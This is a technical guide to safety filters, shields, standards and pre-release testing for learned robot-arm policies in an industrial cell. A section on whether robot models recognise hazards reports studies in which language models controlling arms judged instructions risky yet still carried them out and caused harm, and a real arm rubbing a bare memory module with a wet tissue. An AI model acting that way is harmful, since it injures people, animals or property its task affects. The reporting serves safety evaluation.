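Suppose the gripper is 0.25 m from the wall, and the policy commands 0.8 m/s towards the wall and 0.6 m/s along it. The filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 0.5 m/s and doesn't change the speed along it. This lowers the overall commanded speed from 1.0 to 0.78 m/s and turns the direction of motion by about 13 degrees. If the policy's command already meets the condition, the filter changes nothing.

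A filter can apply one such condition to each part of the arm. The filter in Agarwal (2026), *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and keeps each ellipsoid away from a chosen object. The elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoid, so the filter does not protect against contact there.

### Shielding

A shield checks a whole movement, including the stop at its end, instead of only the next command. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, designed one for arms that learn by trial and error near people. The policy chooses a target five times a second, and the shield runs the following check 250 times a second:

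1. It plans the next 4 ms of the movement, followed by a braking movement along the same path that ends in a complete stop.
2. It calculates the space the arm would sweep and the space the person could reach in that time, assuming that no part of the body moves faster than 2 m/s.
3. If the two spaces do not overlap, the arm makes the next 4 ms of the movement. Otherwise, it brakes along the last stopping path that passed the check.

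The proof is by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe, and takes a step only if a verified stopping path follows that step. It therefore always has a safe way to stop.

Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation with a recording of a person who walks to a table and works there. Without the shield, the arm hit the person in about 20 per cent of episodes with random goals. With it, the moving arm never hit the person, but the person walked into the stationary arm in about 10 per cent of episodes. The arm reached its goal about 65 per cent of the time with or without the shield.

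In a harder test, the person blocked the shortest path. Only the policy that trained with the shield learned to go around. The other policy often collided with the person, which ended the episode before it could learn a way past. These results come from one recording with varied positions and start times, so they are weak evidence about other ways of moving.

A later shield by Thumm and colleagues allows contact if the arm's energy is low enough not to cause injury. They recorded six people doing five tasks beside a stationary robot, then simulated how much of its planned path the robot would have completed under different safety methods.

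| Method | Share of the planned path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop whenever a person is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Stop at the last safe moment, with no contact allowed | 59.2% |
| Shield that allows low-energy contact | 92.6% |

The last figure would probably be lower in the example cell. In most of the simulated contacts, the person had room to move away, so the shield could allow more energy, but at the fixture the arm can trap the operator's hand. Thumm and colleagues use a limit of 0.02 joules for a hand trapped by an edge, and the example arm with two parts exceeds that at about 0.045 m/s.

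### A filter for speed and separation monitoring

Parma and colleagues built a CBF around the SSM rules and tested it on a ceiling-mounted UR10e arm. Their *h* is the smallest distance there would be between the arm and the person if the arm braked now, minus 0.25 m. The filter uses the person's measured speed and acceleration, whereas the plain SSM formula assumes that the person keeps walking towards the robot at a constant speed.

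They compared three controllers in simulated runs of 15,000 seconds (just over four hours), using the same recorded human movements and pick-and-place path. The baseline stays on the path and slows down according to the plain formula. Method I may leave the path to avoid the person. Method II can also slow down along the path, and it limits how far each joint may stray from it.

| | Baseline | Method I | Method II |
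|---|---|---|---|
| Laps completed | 41 | 994 | 789 |
| Path points reached | 100% | 62.91% | 92.91% |
| Average speed, as a share of the planned speed | 15% | not applicable | 81% |
| Mean path error, simulation | stays on the path | 3.8 cm | 1.4 cm |
| Mean path error, real arm | stays on the path | 2.3 cm | 1.1 cm |

Method I completed the most laps but missed more than a third of the points. Multiplying laps by the share of points reached gives the equivalent of about 625 complete laps for Method I and 733 for Method II, so Method II probably did more useful work. Method II's advantage over the baseline is harder to judge, because it completed 19 times as many laps at only about five times the average speed.

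The results do not show that the filter can replace a safety-rated SSM function. A stereo camera tracked the person, and a combined radar and camera sensor, the Inxpect X-300, provided a second check of the person's position. A distributor's page, *Inxpect Safety Radar Equipment*, lists the maker's safety radar as rated PL d and SIL 2. Such a rating covers the radar's detection of people, but not the camera's estimate of 18 body points or the filter's calculations. Parma and colleagues give no performance level for the whole chain, which included Python software on a desktop processor.

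In a live test, *h* sometimes fell below zero while the arm was still moving towards the person. The person had moved faster than the filter predicted, and the arm could not reverse in time. Parma and colleagues suggest increasing the minimum distance. Their conclusion that the method "mathematically guarantees safety" therefore holds only when its predictions are accurate.

An integrator could use this filter with a certified SSM function behind it, but would then lose much of the gain. If the certified function enforces the plain formula, the arm cannot go faster than that formula allows, however good the filter's prediction is. The filter can still prevent stops, but going faster would require a safety-rated version of the prediction and its sensors.

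### How a filter can make the policy fail

The arm in that experiment followed a fixed path, so it could return to it after each detour. A learned policy has no stored path. If a filter pushes the example arm 15 cm to one side to avoid the operator, the camera images may look unlike anything in the recorded demonstrations. The policy's next target may then be poor, even though the filter has prevented a collision.

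Huang and colleagues measured this effect on a real arm with two vision-language-action models, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5. These models are policies that take camera images and a written instruction as input. The tasks were to put a sponge in a basket and to close a drawer, each with an obstacle in the direct path. The table shows how many of 20 runs each version completed.

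| Policy and task | No filter | Filter | Filter and varied demonstrations | Filter and demonstrations with obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 6 | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| π0.5, drawer | 9 | 1 | 15 | 18 |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 7 | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 14 | 8 | 14 | 18 |

Every run without a filter hit the obstacle, including the successful ones, and no run with a filter did. But with a filter, π0.5 completed almost none of its tasks. GR00T N1.5 did worse only on the drawer task, so how much a filter reduces performance depends on the policy and the task.

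The last two columns show a remedy, which is to train the policies on the same number of demonstrations as before but have people perform the task along several different paths. In one version there was no obstacle, and in the other people steered around one. Both versions provided training data from places where a filter might push the arm.

The π0.5 policies still needed the filter after retraining on better demonstrations. Without it, they hit the obstacle in 20 to 35 per cent of runs on the sponge task, and in 50 to 65 per cent when the obstacle differed from those in training.

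### Braking along the planned path

Another remedy is to change only the arm's speed. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, call this path-consistent safety filtering. They designed it for diffusion policies, which produce a short sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers.

The filter turns the sequence into a smooth path through all its points. Up to 1,000 times a second, it checks whether the arm can continue and still stop safely on that path, as in the shields described above. If not, the arm brakes along the path and continues once the check succeeds again. The policy receives images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing the arm does not in itself make the inputs differ from those in training.

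Römer and colleagues tested the policy on a real arm, which sorted blocks while a person took other blocks from the same table. The policy succeeded in 80 per cent of 30 runs with the path-consistent filter and in 43 per cent with a CBF filter. Plots of the gripper's movements showed that the CBF filter often pushed the arm outside the region covered by the demonstrations.

The average success rate across sorting, handing over blocks and feeding was 80 per cent with the path-consistent filter and 79 per cent without it. The unfiltered policies broke the safety limits 56 per cent of the time, and the filtered ones never did.

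In simulation, the policy succeeded in 91 per cent of runs with its usual controller, but in only 70 per cent when the filter converted its commands into joint movements without ever braking. When the filter could brake and allowed no contact, the policy succeeded in 69 per cent. Braking therefore had little effect on the success rate, but an integrator should compare the complete filter with the original controller.

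Path-consistent braking cannot take the arm around an obstacle. If someone leaves a toolbox in the way, the arm stays stopped until a person removes it or the policy generates a new path. Huang and colleagues make this objection, and Römer and colleagues leave stationary obstacles to future work.

This is a minor drawback in the example cell. The bin and fixture stay in place and appear in the demonstrations. The operator moves away after a few seconds, and the arm would have to wait for the operator under SSM anyway. A path-consistent filter is therefore the better first choice there, but a CBF filter is more useful in cells where new obstacles often block the path.

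### What a filter's proof assumes

The proofs for CBFs and shields depend on an accurate model of the robot. If an engineer sets *γ* to 10 in the wall example, the filter allows 1.0 m/s until the gripper is 0.10 m from the wall. The arm needs 0.20 m to brake at 2.5 m/s², so it would cross the boundary even though the formula is correct. An unexpected second part in the gripper can cause the same problem.

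The proofs also hold only if perception is correct or its errors have a known limit. Agarwal's filter updates the position of a moving object every 0.25 seconds. Objects in the simulated tests moved at 50 mm/s, or about 1 cm between updates, while a person walking at 1.6 m/s would move 40 cm. On a real arm, the filter reduced the number of runs in which the arm touched the object from 11 of 16 to 3 of 16, so it does not guarantee that the arm will avoid contact.

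Some filters replace the formula for *h* with a neural network. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes one that predicts whether an action satisfies a rule written in ordinary language. Such a filter could cover hazards that are hard to express as distances, but its predictions may be wrong outside the network's training conditions.

A filter protects only while it is active. *ProbeAct* (2026), a system that helps policies recover from failed attempts, switches its CBF filter off while the arm grips and carries an object. In the example cell, the filter would be off the whole time the arm carries a steel part toward the operator.

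The filter also has to finish its calculation in time. Parma and colleagues' solver found no answer within the 2 ms limit in 0.0004 per cent of cycles, and the arm then repeated the previous command. At 500 cycles a second, that is one miss about every eight minutes, or 43,200 in a year of 6,000 operating hours. A single repeated command usually does no harm, but the proof does not cover it, or a hardware fault in the computer.

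Sometimes no permitted command exists, for example because a person has stepped too close. Parma and colleagues make the arm brake as hard as it can in these cases. Agarwal's implementation carries out the policy's original command, so the filter gives no protection in these cases. An integrator who buys a filter should ask what it does when it finds no solution, and test that case with the safety controller active.

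## Finding the hazards that remain inside the limits

The safety controller in the example cell receives the same joint angles whether the gripper holds a sound part, a cracked one or nothing. A typical safety filter also checks the distance to people and obstacles, but not whether the arm is handling the right part correctly. The integrator therefore has to look separately for harm the arm can cause while staying within every limit.

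### Why the limits and the training conditions are independent

The safety functions check a few measurements: the arm's position and speed, sometimes its force, and its distance from a person. They do not check whether the camera images, the parts or the way the arm handles them match the demonstrations used in training. An arm can therefore stay within every limit while its cameras deliver images unlike any in the training recordings. It can also break a limit in a familiar scene, because the limits are set in the safety controller and the policy usually does not receive them as input.

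The table gives a case from the example cell for each combination.

| | Inside the training conditions | Outside the training conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the limits** | The arm picks a familiar part and loads it correctly at 0.8 m/s. | The parts arrive coated in oil. The policy grips one as if it were dry, and it slips out on the way to the fixture. |
| **Outside the limits** | The arm repeats a wide swing from the demonstrations, but the integrator has since moved the boundary inwards. The safety controller stops the arm. | Someone knocks a camera. The policy aims well past the bin, and the arm crosses the boundary. The safety controller stops the arm. |

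The oily part triggers no stop, because the arm's position and speed are normal before and after it falls.

An arm in an unfamiliar scene may well cross its limits more often, so a rise in stops can be a hint that conditions have changed. But a week without stops does not show that they have stayed the same.

The policy can also fail under the conditions it was trained on. If it drops one part in 100,000 under those conditions, the example cell drops 36 parts a year.

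### Harm without a limit violation

Suppose the arm is at the edge of its permitted zone, carrying a part 1.2 m above the floor and moving towards the fence at 1.0 m/s, when the policy opens the gripper. With *h* as the height and *g* as the acceleration due to gravity, the part falls for a time *t* and travels a horizontal distance *d*:

t = √(2h/g) = √(2 × 1.2/9.81) = 0.49 s

d = v·t = 1.0 × 0.49 = 0.49 m

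The fence is 0.35 m, the arm's stopping distance, from the edge of the zone, so the part would land about 0.15 m beyond the fence line unless the guard contains it. It reaches the fence line about 0.6 m above the floor, where a strong mesh panel would catch it. A light curtain would stop the arm but let the part through.

A 3 kg part that falls from this height lands with about 37 joules of energy. The arm with two parts, treated as a 20 kg mass moving at 1.0 m/s, has 10 joules.

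The slow strip along the boundary does not solve this problem. An arm moving at 0.25 m/s at the outer edge of the strip is only 0.05 m from the fence, and a part released there travels 0.12 m. Carrying parts lower helps. From 0.5 m, a part released at 1.0 m/s at the edge of the zone lands 0.32 m away, just inside the fence line, although it can still bounce or roll. If the bin and fixture are low enough, the integrator can enforce the lower height with a safety-rated boundary.

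Even a spring-closed gripper opens when the policy commands it to. A safety-rated signal could allow it to open only over the bin and the fixture, but a part could still slip out of a poor grip. A 3 kg, 30 cm bar twists the gripper's pads with a torque of about 4.4 newton-metres if the policy holds it by one end, and hardly at all if it holds the middle.

A powered tool adds another hazard. Suppose the integrator fits a spindle to remove sharp edges from the parts, and the policy switches it on while the operator's hand is in the fixture. Monitored standstill does not react, because it monitors only the arm's joints. The signal that stops the arm for the operator therefore has to cut the spindle's power too.

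The policy may also load a cracked part or the wrong type of part. Nobody near the arm is in danger at that moment, but the part may break later in a press or in the finished product. A scale or gauge at the fixture can catch some of these errors without relying on the policy's cameras.

Liquids are a problem for distance-based protection. An arm could lift a hollow part full of water out of a washing bath and carry it over an open electrical cabinet without touching anything. Gu, Cheng and Gao note in *Graph-Fused Vision-Language-Action Models* that ordinary CBF filters use only geometry, so they cannot distinguish putting a lid on a cup from spilling liquid on a laptop. Their own filter uses rules proposed by a language model about which objects must not pass over which others, so it depends on the language model identifying the hazard.

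Even a slow collision can damage the fixture. If the arm, holding two parts, hits a locating pin at 0.25 m/s and stops within 1 mm, the average force is about 625 newtons, enough to bend a thin pin. Later parts then sit crookedly, which may take the policy outside its training conditions.

These hazards need different remedies. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026) separates hazards that a different path can avoid from those that come from the task itself. The arm can carry the water around the cabinet, but no path makes it safe to load a cracked part into a press, so something has to reject the task.

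### What the standard requires

ISO 10218 addresses falling and ejected parts by means other than limits on the arm's speed and position. A table in Part 2 links the Machinery Directive's requirement on falling or ejected objects to the general clause on end-effectors, the standard's term for grippers and other tools. The contents list also shows clauses on end-effector risk reduction, shape and surfaces, safety functions and exchange systems. Another clause covers stopping associated equipment, which is relevant to the spindle.

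The required risk assessment also covers the workpieces, so an integrator who calculates the fence distance from the arm's stopping distance but ignores falling parts has not met the standard.

The standard's purpose is to protect people, so harm to the product is largely outside it. A scratched part is a matter for quality control unless the damage could later injure someone. Ando similarly separates physical safety, such as speed limits and protective stops, from semantic safety (whether the intended outcome is dangerous) and operational safety (whether this robot may perform the action at this place and time). In his terms, loading a cracked part into a press is a semantic failure, and starting the spindle too early is an operational one.

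### How success falls when conditions change

Most of the evidence on how policies perform under changed conditions comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which many recent policies succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. The standard test scenes closely resemble the training scenes, and *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) attributes these high scores largely to memorisation. Several newer benchmarks change the scenes to measure how often the policies still succeed.

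*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested policies under seven kinds of change, one at a time. Without changes, π0, the predecessor of π0.5, completed 94.2 per cent of its tasks, and the open-source policy OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.1 per cent. The table shows their success after each change. The last column gives results from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), whose policy describes movements relative to a frame it derives from the current observation, instead of one fixed in the room.

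| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 15.8% | 59.7% | 69.7% |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% | 66.0% |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% | 80.1% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% | 93.3% |
| Image noise | 79.4% | 76.7% | 84.0% |
| Object layout | 70.4% | 77.1% | 82.1% |

Changes to the camera position and the starting pose mattered most, and both can easily happen in a factory. The 2026 policy performs much better under these changes but still fails about a third of the time. A wrist camera also helps. After the camera change, OpenVLA-OFT had a success rate of 59.7 per cent, compared with 16.8 per cent for a version without the wrist camera.

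Fei and colleagues also changed the target, for example by asking for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to repeat the original action. In the example cell, a robot with this fault would load the wrong part at a permitted speed.

Later benchmarks test newer policies and include changes during a task. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 17 policies with changes present from the start and changes that occur mid-task, such as the target moving. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies 22 kinds of disturbance, including blurred images and delayed commands, to seven policies. *RoboSeed* (2026) gives results for the policy ABot-M0 on the LIBERO-Plus tasks, without additional training. The table includes the highest score among the 17 *LIBERO-Pro2.0* policies for each kind of change.

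| Policy | Test | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Chen and colleagues | 97.0% | 62.7% |
| π0.5 | *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, changed from the start | 93.3% | 66.7% |
| π0.5 | *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, changed mid-task | 93.3% | 73.8% |
| MolmoAct2 (highest) | *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, changed from the start | 97.2% | 71.2% |
| LingBot-VA (highest) | *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, changed mid-task | 98.5% | 81.8% |
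| ABot-M0 | *RoboSeed*, LIBERO-Plus tasks | 96.8% | 80.0% |

Policies are improving, but every policy in these tests still succeeds substantially less often when conditions change. With the seven LIBERO-Plus changes weighted equally, the average success rate is about 56 per cent for π0, 73 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT and 82 per cent for the 2026 policy.

In tests by Chen and colleagues, covering part of the camera image reduced the policies' success rate more than any other disturbance, to about a third of its original level on average. In the example cell, an operator who leans over the fixture could block a camera in the same way. Delayed commands cut the success rate by about half. Some policies also fail abruptly as a disturbance grows. π0.5 kept 67 per cent of its original success rate with mild motion blur but almost none with strong blur.

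*LIBERO-Pro2.0* describes policies that still make the grasping movement after someone has removed the target. It is more cautious than its predecessor about the cause, noting that this behaviour alone does not prove memorisation. In the example cell, the arm might close its gripper without picking anything up and then move to the fixture empty, again without breaking a limit.

Changes can also be much worse in combination. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 69.6 per cent of runs with one change and 94.2 per cent with another. If the effects were independent, it should have succeeded in about two-thirds of runs with both changes, but it succeeded in only 12.5 per cent. The other four policies in this comparison fell to similar levels. The benchmark has eight tasks, so each policy may have completed one task reliably and failed the rest.

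Additional training helps with some changed conditions more than others. Training π0.5 further on 80 demonstrations that included changed conditions raised its average success on other tasks from 47.9 to 70.1 per cent. Success rose from 19.8 to 96.3 per cent with an obstacle in the path, but only from 8.1 to 20.8 per cent with a changed camera.

Developers can also add checks and recovery steps around a policy without retraining it. In *Zetta ζ* (2026), such additions raised success on one set of changed LIBERO tasks from 31.0 to 92.5 per cent. The system built them up on the same tasks, so the result is stronger evidence about fixing known problems than about handling new ones.

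### Evidence from real robots

On real arms, too, a camera change can reduce success more than a lighting change. *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that dimming the room from about 300 to 27 lux reduced success from 49 to 46 of 50 trials. All three additional failures were in one task, sweeping a cylinder. With the camera view rotated by about 13 degrees, only 11 of 50 trials succeeded.

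Camera images can stay almost as bright when a room gets much darker. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) compared four policies on a low-cost arm in 80 trials, at the original light level and at about one-eleventh of it. The images were barely darker at the lower level, so the trials were a better test of the cameras than of the policies. To check whether a lighting change has altered the policy's input, an integrator should compare camera images as well as light-meter readings.

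Newer policies also perform better on real robots. *WLA³* (2026) reports an average success rate of 81.9 per cent on six tasks with unfamiliar object positions, lighting and backgrounds. π0.5, trained on the same demonstrations, reached about 66 per cent.

Adapting a policy to one factory task can take several rounds of work. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes how engineers at a Siemens factory in Erlangen trained π0.5 to pick a transparent bag from a pile and push it into a cardboard package. They repeatedly recorded data, trained the policy and tested it, adding demonstrations of how to recover from failures. They collected 2,535 episodes, about ten hours of data. The bag also has to lie below the level at which the package closes, and limiting the arm's motion does not ensure that it does.

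A success rate does not measure harm. One failed run may miss the part harmlessly, while another drops it on someone's foot. Even a successful run may leave a part leaning in the fixture, where it can fall on the operator's hand. *SafeStage* (2026) therefore scores task success separately from safety before, during and after the task, including whether the robot leaves unstable objects behind.

### Whether robot models recognise hazards

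A policy that recognised a dangerous scene could decline the task, and some developers are working towards this. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes reasoning about the consequences of an action as one layer of safety, and low-level systems such as collision avoidance as another.

In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They used ISO 10218-1 as one source for a list of physical constraints. The three leading models of the time averaged 92.3 per cent accuracy at identifying the likely injury in written scenarios. When the models had to apply a robot's physical limits to an image, they violated those limits in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases.

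The leading models made the most errors on the shape and type of the gripper. In one example, the robot had a simple clamp that could not hold objects whose weight would make them rotate. All three models chose an unsafe place to grip, the same mistake as holding a steel bar by one end. Newer models have since replaced these three.

Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, tested more recent models in 91 simulated household scenes where following the instruction would cause harm, such as closing a microwave door with a cat in the way. They compared general-purpose models, which controlled a robot arm through commands such as "pick" and "place", with vision-language-action policies, which controlled it directly. They first asked the general-purpose models whether each instruction was risky, then had them carry it out.

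| Model | Judged risky when asked | Refused when in control | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| π0.5 | not asked | 0% | 19.0% |
| π0.5 with further training | not asked | 0% | 34.6% |

In the remaining runs, the model failed without causing the harm. GPT-6 Luna, a faster and cheaper model, judged more instructions risky than the other three but refused far fewer of them. In about half of the harmful runs across all 12 general-purpose models, the model never mentioned the hazard or the victim. The models refused least often when only the image revealed the danger, at 18.2 per cent, compared with 37.4 per cent when the instruction stated it. Reminding the models that the people and animals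 in the images were living beings raised the overall refusal rate from 27.3 to 36.6 per cent.

The results for π0.5 are more relevant to the example cell, whose policy also outputs only movements. The original π0.5 caused less harm than most of the general-purpose models, mainly because it seldom completed the task. Further training on harmless demonstrations with similar objects and actions made it more capable, and the share of harmful runs rose from 19.0 to 34.6 per cent. Extending the training to cover a task can therefore increase harm if the demonstrations never show when to stop.

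The scenes were simulated, and the software checked only whether objects reached a dangerous arrangement. A factory cell also has fewer kinds of object than a home. But a similar failure has happened on a real arm. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, had GPT-6 Astra write and run the arm's control code and asked it to wipe an object. The object was a bare computer memory module, clearly visible to the wrist camera, and the arm rubbed it with a wet tissue. They ran this trial once, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

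An integrator should therefore not rely on the policy to reject a cracked part or wait for the operator before starting the spindle. In the example cell, a gauge at the fixture has to reject the part, and a safety-rated interlock has to keep the spindle off.

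## Stating the training conditions and testing the policy before release

A gauge and an interlock deal with hazards that someone has thought of. How often the arm drops, jams or misplaces a part still depends on whether conditions resemble those in the policy's training data. Before release, the integrator has to write down the training conditions and measure how often the policy fails within them.

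### Listing the conditions

Developers of self-driving cars call such a list an operational design domain (ODD). It names the conditions in which the system should work, such as road types, weather and times of day. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, divide an ODD into parameters, their ranges and the relationships between the parameters. Some ranges are obvious, but the relationships can be almost impossible to state in advance.

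AMLAS, a method for building a safety argument for a machine-learning component, turns the list into data requirements. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) demonstrate it on a camera system that detects stop signs in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. They list six features, such as rain, fog and glare, with three or four levels each, and require the detector to stay accurate across all of them. They also require the data to be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. In the example cell, this would mean recording with the same cameras and gripper, removing demonstrations with bad grips, including enough examples of rare parts, and covering the combinations of conditions that can occur.

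Similar lists for robot arms are starting to appear. *ROBOGATE* (2026) describes pick-and-place work with eight parameters, including friction, mass (up to 2 kg) and size (up to 12 cm). The example cell's 3 kg parts and 30 cm bars would be outside those ranges. Ando's *Deployment intelligence for physical AI* adds conditions that a camera can't see, such as workflow rules and network quality.

The table is a possible sheet for the example cell. Its ranges are illustrative, and a real integrator would take them from the recordings.

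| Condition | Permitted range | Check during operation |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | 35 listed types, 3 kg each, up to 30 cm long | Barcode on the bin |
| Part surface | Dry bare steel | No sensor; a person inspects each batch |
| Poses in the bin | Loose pile of 10 to 200 parts | Scale under the bin; no sensor for interlocked parts |
| Lighting | Image brightness and colour within the range of the recordings | Software measures every image |
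| Camera placement | Within 5 mm and 1 degree of the recorded position | Camera views a printed marker before each shift |
| Gripper wear | Up to 2 mm worn off the pads | Technician measures weekly; no sensor for friction |
| Arm's starting pose | Within 2 mm of the taught position | Joint sensors |
| Instruction | One fixed sentence | Software compares the text |
| People in view | Operator's gloved hands at the fixture | Scanner detects the person, but not gloves or a blocked camera view |

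Software can check the instruction and the starting pose before every pick. Checking the camera before each shift is weaker, because a knock to the camera soon afterwards can go unnoticed for hours. If no sensor detects a condition, such as a film of oil, the integrator must inspect for it or include the variation in the demonstrations.

The lighting row uses images instead of light-meter readings because a camera's automatic settings can hide or create differences. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, the front camera's images matched the training recordings more closely in dim light than at the original light level, where their colours were 47 per cent more saturated. Reconnecting a camera can also reset its exposure or white balance without warning, according to the paper. An integrator should therefore write down these settings and not change them after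 recording the demonstrations, even if one looks wrong.

A camera on the arm's wrist may need a tighter position tolerance than a fixed external camera. In simulated tests, *RoboLab* (2026) found that success often required the wrist camera to stay close to its normal position, while the policies tolerated more movement of the external camera.

Limiting the conditions a policy must handle can be easier than training it to handle more of them. For example, the Siemens engineers in *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* installed light panels and added fixtures to hold the bin and the package in place.

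### Missing combinations

Even a complete sheet only approximates the training data. Suppose engineers record four types of part, three fill levels of the bin and two kinds of lighting, but record the fourth type only in a full bin by day. All nine values appear in the data, so each row of the sheet looks covered. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines a measure that reveals the gap:

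coverage = combinations in the data / possible combinations

If the engineers recorded everything else, the data contain 23 of the 26 possible pairs of values (88 per cent) and 19 of the 24 full combinations (79 per cent). A night shift that picks the fourth type from a half-empty bin is outside the training conditions, even though each item on the sheet is within its range.

The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of conditions. As Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) explain in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, *N* conditions with *k* values each have *kN* values in total but *k*ᴺ combinations. The six features in the AMLAS example have 21 values and 1,728 combinations. Paterson and colleagues want data for every viable combination, which would be impractical for most integrators to record on a real arm.

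Policies can cope with some new combinations. On a real arm, a policy that Gao and colleagues trained on varied demonstrations succeeded in 59 of 90 trials with unfamiliar combinations, compared with 22 of 90 for one trained on the same amount of unvaried data. But the first policy still failed in about a third of the trials, and *LIBERO-Pro2.0* shows that newer policies can also fail under combined changes.

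Measured conditions such as brightness and camera angle have the same problem. Christensen and colleagues point out that the smallest convex shape around the recorded points may include conditions outside the true domain. They instead give each recorded point *i* a score αᵢ(x), which is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The scores combine into:

α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x))

A condition *x* counts as inside the domain if α(x) reaches a set threshold, so an empty region between two clusters of recordings can count as outside. Christensen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and an aviation case. In the example cell, the method could cover brightness and camera angle, but not oil, because nobody measures it.

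### A test plan

Paterson and colleagues require the final tests to be independent of development, because developers who see the test cases may tune the policy to them. They also want the test data to include more than the usual share of difficult but realistic cases. In the example cell, a separate team could choose the parts and fill the bins.

| Stage | What the testers change | Picks |
|---|---|---|
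| Baseline | Nothing; fresh bins within the sheet's ranges | 3,000 |
| Held-out parts | Five part types that are not in the training data | 300 per type |
| Single changes | One condition, moved to the edge of its range or just beyond | 300 per change |
| Combined changes | Two or more conditions together | 100 per combination |

Testing one change at a time helps to identify the cause of a failure. Tests that combine changes are also necessary because, according to *VLA-GAUGE* (2026), they expose weaknesses that single-change tests often miss. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) adds that overall success rates cannot show whether a policy that succeeds from a given starting arrangement under each of two changes also succeeds under both together. Testers should therefore run the policy from the same arrangement of parts with neither change, with each change alone and with both.

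Testers can use a covering array, the shortest list of tests that includes every pair of values. For the AMLAS features, this takes at least 16 tests instead of 1,728. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites evidence that combinations of two to four inputs reveal more than 90 per cent of ordinary software failures. It cautions that a neural network may be sensitive to one particular combination of properties, so testing every pair is a minimum.

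The team has to define success before the first pick. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands. Of these, 98 stated a success criterion, no two of them the same, and only 70 gave the number of trials. For the example cell, success could mean that the part sits flat in the fixture within six seconds. The team should count harmful failures separately. *ROBOGATE* distinguishes missed grasps, lost grips, collisions and timeouts, and allows no collisions.

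Scoring should be blind, because someone who wants the policy to pass may accept a slightly crooked part. In *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), the operator runs all the policies from one starting arrangement in random order, without knowing which is which, before moving to the next arrangement. This order also spreads changes in lighting, wear and the operator's attention evenly across the policies. If there is only one policy, someone can score photographs of the fixture without knowing which test condition they show.

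The team also has to fix the number of picks in advance. If it instead tests until it sees 20 successes in a row, a policy that fails one pick in ten will pass after 72 picks on average, or about seven minutes in the example cell. Teams that want to stop early need a test designed for it. The procedure in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) for comparing two policies keeps a preset confidence level no matter when the team stops, and it needed up to 70 per cent fewer trials than standard methods.

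Picks from one bin are not fully independent, because a bad pick can wedge the next part. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), an industrial benchmark with the same problem, recommends treating a whole run as the unit of analysis or accounting for the dependence. If failures cluster by bin, 300 picks from three bins are closer to three observations than to 300.

The Siemens engineers tested the policy in stages, starting with easy arrangements of bags and removing the constraints one by one. They required at least 70 per cent success before each new round of data collection. In the final tests, the policy emptied bins of 30 bags, and its success rate fell short of expectations. Of the failures in tests without constraints, 65 per cent left some of the bag's contents on top of the product and 23 per cent involved picking up several bags. The engineers traced many failures to poor camera views, which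 they could not have identified from the success rate alone.

### How precise a careful evaluation is

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute, 2025) reports an unusually rigorous evaluation. It compares policies first trained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations of many tasks with policies trained on only one task. The team ran 1,800 real-world trials, usually 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition, and up to 200 for each combination in simulation.

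The evaluators did not know which policy they were running. They recreated each starting scene by matching the live camera image to a stored one. Other people rechecked about 27 per cent of nearly 2,700 real runs, including earlier ones, and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3 per cent of them.

After additional training on each task, the broadly trained policies were measurably better on 2 of 3 familiar real tasks. In simulation, they were better on 3 of 16 tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 under changed conditions.

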